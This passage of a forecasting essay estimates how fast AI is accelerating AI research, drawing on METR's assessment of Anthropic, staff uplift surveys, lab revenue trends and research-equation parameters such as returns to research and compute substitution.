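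The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI also writes longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Correcting for the rough central estimate of 1.83 lowers uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.5x would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast.

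### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of this evidence starts from individual workers. In November 2026 METR published an assessment that starts instead from how fast Anthropic's models improve.

METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations.

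Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying the information could help competitors. METR could disclose which of its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9x, 95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x |
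| Same data under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or nearly two years' worth in one year. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so the measured speed may not hold for messier work.

The earlier rate is the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that begins about when Ho and colleagues dated the start of faster growth, April 2024. The 1.9x comes on top of that increase, so calibrating a model to growth before 2024 and multiplying by 1.9 will give too low a rate.

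METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too steep. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals distorts the comparison. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could still use the public models alone to argue for a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but the unreleased internal models make that hard to maintain. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a smaller speedup for the year, of 1.15x to 1.3x.

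METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues relied on this assessment when they revised their forecasts that month.

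If progress runs at 1.9x the baseline rate and AI causes 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds 0.72, for an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.7x. Taking 80% of 1.9 would give 1.5x, which wrongly credits AI with part of the progress that would have happened anyway.

### The threshold of two

The difference between 1.7x and 2x matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the policy's two conditions. Overall progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it may imminently meet these conditions. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met them.

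In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

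Whether the estimate is above or below 2x shouldn't carry much weight in a model, because the 95% interval for the benchmark trend runs from 1.5x to 2.8x even before deciding how much to attribute to AI.

### R&D compute as a rival explanation

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80% figure and argues that AI's share of the speedup is below half. An AI that makes researchers more productive gives them more ideas to test, so a sensible lab buys more computing power for experiments. If AI raises labor K-fold and the lab also raises R&D compute K-fold, Greenblatt's rule gives a speedup of K^0.55 × K^0.45. On a log scale, labor accounts for 55% of that speedup and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that ratio gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained.

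METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer him, because a lab can expand its experiments greatly without training a larger model.

The argument's weakest assumption is that extra compute costs no more than the compute Anthropic already had. If the price rises as a lab takes chips away from paying customers, the lab will buy less compute, and AI will account for more of the speedup. For AI to supply 80% of the speedup and compute only 20%, R&D compute must have grown by a factor of only K^0.31, which is 1.5x rather than 4x when labor uplift is 4x. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of his post, adds that the marginal cost of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for this to happen. One of the employees METR interviewed named ideas and compute as the remaining bottlenecks, which fits Tadepalli's account.

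Still, he infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives. R&D compute was presumably also growing quickly before October 2025, and the earlier rate already reflects that growth, so only an increase beyond the old trend could explain an acceleration. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute, and data going back to 2024 would do much to settle the question. Until then, 44% and 80% are both defensible, and a modeler should draw AI's share from a range that includes both.

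Both sides can also be right, in a sense. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused that growth in compute too. But a takeoff model with R&D compute as a separate input already includes that growth, so attributing it to AI as well would count it twice.

### From acceleration back to labor uplift

The dispute changes how much labor uplift METR's result implies. The table applies Greenblatt's rule in reverse to the 1.7x figure, under different assumptions about the two kinds of compute.

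| | R&D compute on its old trend | R&D compute raised in step with labor |
|---|---|---|
| All of the progress is software | 2.6x | 1.7x |
| A third comes from larger training runs | 3.7x | 2.1x |

The bottom row suits a capability index better, because such an index rises with training compute as well as with better software. If the all-developer figure of 1.4x is right instead, AI's 80% amounts to 1.3x, and the top left entry falls from 2.6x to 1.7x.

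Cotra's estimate is much higher. She reasons that for software alone to double overall progress, it must advance perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. She treats labor and experiment compute as equally important, so the labor uplift is the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x. Unlike Greenblatt's rule, her estimate also accounts for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner, so that after some months a lab needs still more labor to maintain the new speed. That brings her to about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty.

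She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. The match is not very reassuring, because people's reports have far exceeded measurements before. Her point about easy ideas is sound, though. A modeler who ignores it will underestimate the uplift behind an acceleration that has lasted a year, by an amount that depends on the returns to research.

### Extrapolating uplift to the Automated Coder

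The simple version of the AI Futures Project's coding-uplift anchor has three parameters: uplift today, the doubling time of uplift minus one, and uplift at AC. The group subtracts one to measure only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1x means AI adds nothing.

Kokotajlo's values are a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at AC. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. That takes 21 months, which puts AC around May 2028, counting from August 2026. An easy mistake is to double uplift itself, which would take only 3.3 doublings to go from 2 to 20 and put AC in January 2028.

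| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Doublings | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| doubling time is 7 months | 4.2 | February 2029 |
| uplift at AC is 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The doubling time is the least certain of the three. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which means it doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Respondents to METR's survey reported an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for a year later, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Their forecast of 2.5x for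 March 2027 implies 20 months.

The group argues that staff probably exaggerate, but that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. That is true if people inflate uplift minus one by a constant factor, but not if they inflate uplift itself. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up by 1.2x when their true speed was about 0.83x, an overstatement by a factor of 1.44. Dividing the survey results by 1.44 turns 1.25x into 0.87x and 4x into 2.8x. Uplift minus one then starts out negative, so it has no doubling time. Any trend that starts so close to 1x is extremely sensitive to bias in its first point.

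METR's assessment suggests a different starting value. If all of the labor uplift came from programming, and programming used to take half of researchers' time, coding uplift is the square of labor uplift. The 2.6x from the table then becomes 6.8x, and the 1.7x becomes 2.9x. If we count from October 2026 and keep Kokotajlo's other two values, AC arrives in July 2027 with the 6.8x uplift and in March 2028 with the 2.9x uplift. The date of AC therefore shifts by about eight months depending on whether Anthropic also expanded its experiments.

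In the full AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The modeler sets today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates how much capability AC requires. The doubling time shortens as AC approaches, but slower growth in computing power can lengthen it again. Brendan Halstead thinks uplift growth could also slow if AI's technical skill improves faster than its judgment and trustworthiness. People would then still have to check AI's work, and uplift would grow only as fast as they could hand that checking over to AI.

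## Using AI company revenue as evidence

Most estimates of uplift come from the labs' own staff or from small trials, whereas revenue depends on customers, who have little reason to keep paying for AI that doesn't help them. Revenue is therefore evidence of capability on the work people want done, not just on benchmarks, and a company that files its accounts with a regulator can't easily exaggerate it. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and took this as a sign that coding agents had become much more useful.

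### Booked and annualized revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a past period, such as a quarter or a year. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a recent period, often a month, scaled up to twelve months. If a company's revenue grows steadily by 4.1x a year, its annualized revenue in late December is 1.9 times its booked revenue for the year. At 10x a year, the ratio is 2.6. Dividing this year's annualized figure by last year's booked figure therefore exaggerates growth by the same factor.

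Companies don't all calculate annualized revenue the same way. Epoch AI points out that some reports give annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds the money from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage. Leaked figures can also conflict. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but later press reports put its annualized revenue for that time at about $50 billion. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* put at $10 billion.

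Anthropic's numbers are more reliable because it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the second- and third-quarter figures. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the annualized figures for the start of the year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, start of 2026 | about $21B | $9B | $30B |
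| Booked, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7B | $11.6B | $18.3B |
| Booked, third quarter of 2026 | $10B | $17B | $27B |
| Third quarter × 4 | $40B | $68B | $108B |
| Growth from second to third quarter, as a yearly multiple | about 5x | 4.6x | 4.7x |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it was a year earlier, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company expects growth to stay below its historical pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026).

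You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined annualized revenue grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5x from January to August 2026. Based on third-quarter figures, growth has returned to about the 2025 rate.

### Extrapolating to the size of the economy

The crudest way to use revenue is to extend the trend until AI companies earn as much as the whole world economy produces. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, starting from $20 billion and growth of 4.1x a year:

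log₁₀(100,000 ÷ 20) ÷ log₁₀(4.1) = 3.70 ÷ 0.61 = 6.0 years

The $100 trillion (100,000 billion) is a rough figure for the world economy, and the $20 billion is close to OpenAI's revenue alone at the time. The calculation gives the end of 2031.

A lower target may make more sense, since AI could do most office work long before its makers earned $100 trillion. Epoch AI has estimated what the world pays for work that people can do remotely. Labor receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the world total would be $30 trillion if such jobs were as common elsewhere, or perhaps $20 trillion since they are less common. The table starts from the two labs' combined $105 billion in August 2026.

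| Yearly growth | Years to $20 trillion | Years to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| 3x | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 4.1x | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 7.5x | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The assumed growth rate matters more than the revenue target and is harder to defend, because fast-growing companies nearly always slow down as they get bigger. You and Bye, whose own extrapolation gives about six years at 3x growth a year, call the method very naive. The AI Futures Project gives it some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off, that revenue trends change all the time, and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

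The usual reply is that AI could be an exception because in principle it can do every kind of work. That may be right, but we are using the forecast to estimate whether and when AI will be able to do so. Someone who doubts that it will has no reason to expect the trend to continue.

The result also depends on which company's revenue one extrapolates. Epoch AI extrapolated the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia and estimated that it would take seven to eight years to reach $20 trillion.

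### Tying revenue to capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project replaced time with capability. It fits leading-company revenue as an exponential function of the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score:

revenue = R₀ × m^((ECI − 161) ÷ 15)

R₀ is the leading company's annualized revenue in August 2026, when the frontier was at 161 points, and revenue is multiplied by m for every 15 points the frontier gains. So far m has been about 10. The forecaster then guesses the leading company's revenue when the Automated Coder (AC) arrives, and the formula converts that guess into a capability requirement.

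The group uses revenue growth of 5x to 7x a year, although Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown 10x a year for several years. With the ECI rising 15 points a year, this gives an m of 5 to 7. The table shows the results for three illustrative revenue levels, starting from the $65 billion that Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July.

| Revenue at AC | ECI required if m = 6 | AC at 5x a year | AC at 7x a year | AC at 10x a year |
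|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 174 | July 2027 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| $1 trillion | 184 | April 2028 | December 2027 | October 2027 |
| $3 trillion | 193 | December 2028 | July 2028 | March 2028 |

A revenue forecast based on the ECI can account for changes in the pace of research. The ECI level that corresponds to $1 trillion in revenue is 23 points away, which would take 18 months at 15 points a year. It would take 14 months if AI speeds up research so that the ECI rises 20 points a year, or 27 months if growth in computing power slows and the ECI rises only 10 points a year.

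The group goes below 10x mainly because it expects Anthropic's growth to slow soon. It says it also adjusts by intuition for factors the formula leaves out, such as the share of compute that serves customers and the profit margin on serving them.

The data support the lower figure better than that suggests, because part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, and a model of the leading company should exclude that part. The leading company's revenue grew 5x in a year, from $13 billion in August 2025 (OpenAI) to $65 billion in August 2026 (Anthropic).

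Costs also limit revenue growth. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4x a year, and its revenue could grow much faster than that because the company started with heavy losses. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash donations, rose from −13% in the first quarter of 2026 to 19% in the second, then fell to 15% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). At a 15% margin, costs are 85% of revenue. If revenue then grew 10x a year and costs 4x, costs would be 34% of revenue after one year and 14% after two, and competitors would surely undercut prices that far above cost. So either revenue growth will slow toward that of compute spending, or compute spending will speed up. Epoch AI expects that once the top labs use a much larger share of the world's AI compute, their revenue growth could slow as well.

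### What else moves revenue

If capability alone drove revenue, m would be fairly stable, but it hasn't been. Assuming the ECI rose at a steady 15 points a year, Anthropic's booked revenue grew at about 35x per 15 points from the first quarter to the second and 4.6x from the second to the third.

One possible reason for the burst, according to You and Bye, is that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT did earlier. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion annualized in 2023, then its growth slowed to 3x in 2024. If revenue comes in jumps like these, a smooth curve fitted across one of them will overestimate growth until AI crosses the next threshold. Nobody knows how many thresholds are left or how far apart they are.

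Revenue also grows as more people adopt existing AI. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. That number had grown more than 12-fold in a year, about as fast as revenue, so a good deal of the growth probably came from wider adoption. You and Bye argue that if the two labs' revenue passes $300 billion and capabilities then freeze in August 2027, AI will still eventually be a trillion-dollar industry. So the leading company could reach the revenue a forecaster had assigned to AC without having any AI that meets the definition of AC.

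A single company's revenue depends heavily on how its models compare with its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter mostly to a temporary decline in the practical quality of its models relative to competitors', and expects growth to pick up in the fourth. OpenAI's sales then stalled after customers responded poorly to GPT-6.2, though neither company's AI had become less capable. Adding the labs' revenue together removes most of this effect, which is a reason to prefer combined revenue even though the AI Futures Model follows a single leading project.

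Competition also pushes revenue below the value customers get. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage but without those cuts and discounts, its revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. The effect is much larger over longer periods, because the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A task that AI did for $100 in 2025 might bring in $10 to $20 in 2026, though it is worth as much to the customer as before.

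Conversely, a lab with patient investors can sell below cost to win customers. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Much of the loss presumably came from research and training, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's prices are below the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, but this has little effect on forecasts. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of the price, Anthropic's total revenue would be about 10% lower by OpenAI's method. With revenue growing 6x a year, a 10% difference shifts a forecast by less than a month.

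Adding up AI companies' revenue can count the same money twice when they sell to each other. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding app whose maker pays a lab $60 for the model behind it, the two companies report a combined $160 in revenue. Counting only the labs' revenue avoids this, but the lab's $60 may still depend on investors who are subsidizing the app. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so trouble at a few of them would affect its revenue trend.

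The most serious problem for a takeoff model is that revenue depends on how a lab splits its chips between customers and internal use. If its total stock quadruples in a year and it cuts the share serving customers from a half to a quarter, the compute serving customers only doubles. A lab might well do this as AI gets better at research, which would make chips more valuable inside the company. Revenue growth could therefore slow just before AC, and a forecaster would mistake the slowdown for a sign that AC was further away.

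Unreleased models bring in no revenue. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Until then, revenue from customers reflected only the value of older models. The AI Futures Project defines AC by what AI can do inside a lab, so revenue will always lag somewhat behind it.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
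|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025: OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | over $20B | about $21B |
| Epoch AI, early 2026: Anthropic overtakes OpenAI | mid-2026 | happened by the end of July |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company's annualized revenue in 2026 | $55B | $65B by the end of July |
| An early Anthropic projection for all of 2027 | $34.5B | $33.3B in the first nine months of 2026 |
| OpenAI's internal target for the end of November 2026 | about $62B | about $50B |

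Epoch AI got the first of these right simply by extending OpenAI's growth of 3.2x a year for a few months. For the second, it compared Anthropic's growth of 10x a year since reaching $1 billion with OpenAI's 3.4x. It was cautious about the result, noting that Anthropic had grown at only 7x a year since July 2025, so a slowdown might already have begun, and that both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026.

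Anthropic's growth sped up instead. At 7x a year, it would have grown from $9 billion to $28 billion by the end of July, and at 10x to about $34 billion, but it reached $65 billion. The slower third quarter is stronger evidence of a slowdown than Epoch AI had then, because it comes from the company's own accounts, but it is only one quarter.

*AI 2027* is the most useful comparison for calibration because it predicted capability as well as revenue. Revenue exceeded its predictions, but the AI Futures Project estimated in August that overall progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with the speedup of AI research further behind than most other measures. Customers evidently paid more for a given level of capability than the forecasters had expected, so revenue alone would have made AI progress look ahead of schedule.

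## Parameters the data do not settle

Revenue, uplift and benchmark scores reflect how fast AI has improved while people did most of the research. A takeoff model also has to predict what happens once AIs do most of it. Even accurate measurements of past growth are a poor guide to that, because staff, chips and software efficiency all grew together, whereas in a software-driven takeoff AI labor grows much faster than the supply of chips.

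### The research equation

Most takeoff models use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency and I is research input. The exponent λ sets how much extra input speeds up progress at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

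If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant. The growth of input then exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ × (growth of I) = β × (growth of A), and

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of I

Both growth rates are in natural logs. The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Suppose AI supplies the research input on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

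Even an exact value of r would not determine the speed of takeoff, because steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/β. With r at 1.6, λ = 1 and β = 0.63 fit the past equally well as λ = 0.3 and β = 0.19. If automation suddenly multiplies research labor by 100, software progress speeds up 100-fold in the first case and 4-fold in the second. After that, each doubling of efficiency takes 23% less time than the one before in the first case, but only 7% less in the second.

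A sudden jump in research input would separate the two. Suppose input normally doubles every year, then doubles once overnight and returns to its usual growth. If λ is 1, the pace of progress doubles at once, but half the gain is gone within seven months because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. If λ is 0.3, the pace rises by only 23%, and half of that gain lasts almost three years. Labs have mostly grown smoothly, so there have been few such jumps.

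### Which research input to count

Whether a model predicts that progress will accelerate or slow down after automation depends on the research input used to estimate r. Suppose efficiency grows 3x a year. If the input is labor, and labor doubles every year, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6, and progress accelerates. If the input grows 4x a year with compute, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.8, and progress slows down.

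One compromise is to average the inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much labs spend on each. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* justifies this by assuming that labs spend their money well, in which case an input's share of spending equals its contribution to research. The middle column below uses weights of one third for labor and two thirds for compute.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | r, labor only | r, weighted average | r, compute only |
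|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3x | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 6x | 2.58 | 1.55 | 1.29 |

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r using two measures of research input. Using the number of papers published in a field, their central estimates of r were above 1 for every field they looked at. The second measure was OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT, when compute spending grew about 3.7x a year and staff about 2.3x. If compute gets two thirds of the weight and efficiency grows 3x a year, r is 0.96.

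Other estimates are just as close to the threshold. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relied mainly on computer vision, while Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast efficiency and research input had grown in several fields. Tadepalli divided the growth of inference efficiency by the growth of lab staff, and collected the other results:

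| Estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Inference efficiency, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Several fields, Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 |

The input data are incomplete, and more years of the same data won't fix that. Language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind these models. Counting only the labs' staff and chips leaves out academic research. Academia's staff and chips have probably grown more slowly than the labs', so including them would raise r.

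Records from inside the labs would help most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for data on the training compute of models released since 2024 and on how R&D spending is split among researchers, experiments, data and the inference that AI agents use for research. This inference may already have broken the old trend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing 2026 efficiency growth by the growth of human staff alone will therefore give too high a value of r.

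### Whether labor can replace R&D compute

The condition r > 1 assumes that research input keeps pace with the number of AI researchers. But in a software-only takeoff, the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. At σ = 0, each experiment needs fixed amounts of both, so extra labor is useless without extra chips. When σ is above 1, labor can make up for almost any shortage of chips, for instance through more careful experimental design.

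The table shows how much research input rises when compute is fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.83 | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 32x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330x | no limit |

The values 0 and 2.58 are roughly the two estimates of σ that Whitfill and Wu (2025) got from the same data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how much labs increased compute per employee in response. If a 1% fall in the relative price goes with 2.58% more compute per employee, σ is 2.58.

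In the second version, the input was the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computation got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, a value the model does not allow but one that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth in each case. If σ is above 1, r > 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share must exceed 1. With labor's share at a third, that product is 0.63 for Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate of r, 1.89, and 0.52 for the 1.55 in the earlier table, which comes from efficiency growing 6x a year. If σ is below 1, explosive growth happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

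Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

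Davidson discussed the same problem a few months earlier in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He used a σ of 0.83 as an example, which caps the speedup of software progress at about 30-fold however many AIs do the research. The cap is a bottleneck in the long run, but a 30-fold speedup still fits two and a half years of progress into a month. One commenter objected that the ratio of compute to labor has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which would be odd if the two were strong complements. Davidson found this convincing and concluded that σ should be above 0.83 in the simple model. He thought the objection was weaker if research depends on near-frontier experiments, presumably because the supply of those has changed much less.

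Some experimental evidence favors the pessimistic case. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate.

More historical data probably won't settle whether compute and researchers are complements because, as Davidson says, it is very hard to tell which one caused progress when both rise together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a much cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the answers are 1.4x, 1.3x and 2x, the managers think the two inputs are complements, because the combined gain is larger than 1.4 × 1.3, or about 1.8x.

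### The value of research taste

The research equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to running more AI workers on the same chips and the returns to widening the range of tasks they can do both exceed 1.

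Tadepalli puts the second at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. He assumes that research work is spread across task lengths as the longer tasks in METR's suite are, so that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This is a large assumption, because METR chose its tasks to test AI, not to represent a lab's work. His model also leaves out experiment compute, and counts AI that is better than the best people only as more efficient.

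The AI Futures Model takes nearly the opposite approach and makes research taste the main driver of takeoff. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated whether better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of AI's research speedup arrive sooner than the last. The answer depends on three parameters:

- how much more valuable a top researcher's chosen experiments are than a median researcher's
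- how quickly AIs' taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly ideas get harder to find

In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling is shorter than the one before, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the group's older *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months in the median case and 17 months at the *AI 2027* rate. The model's simulated takeoffs are faster than these figures because compute keeps growing and coding still helps a little.

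The 38% is the share of the forecasters' own guesses that fall on one side of a threshold, not a measured frequency. They estimated how fast taste improves by looking at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on other measures and assuming that taste would be similar.

In August 2026, an evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research gave the forecasters more direct evidence. In preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks with verifiable answers. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland then raised his parameter for how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7x to 4x. Halstead chose 2.69 and 4.35x, and Kokotajlo stayed at 3 and 4x. Their values for the first parameter still range from 2.3 to 3, a much larger difference than Lifland's change of 0.2.

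Other tests have similar limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The comparison shows progress, but it doesn't measure how much more the better decisions were worth. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether an AI prefers the same ones as experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. An AI with better taste than the judges would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, so the benchmark can't detect superhuman taste, which is what matters most after AI research is fully automated.

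A better test would have people and several generations of AI choose from the same list of experiments, then run every experiment on the list. The results would show how much good choices are worth and how quickly AIs get better at making them. The test would be expensive, since the experiments that matter most use a lot of compute.

### The ceiling on software efficiency

Gains in software efficiency cannot accelerate forever, because any given ability requires some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how software might become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains could be, then asked others to review the answers. Davidson calls the resulting estimates especially speculative. He has also accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations.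 A wider range would put more weight on very large intelligence explosions.

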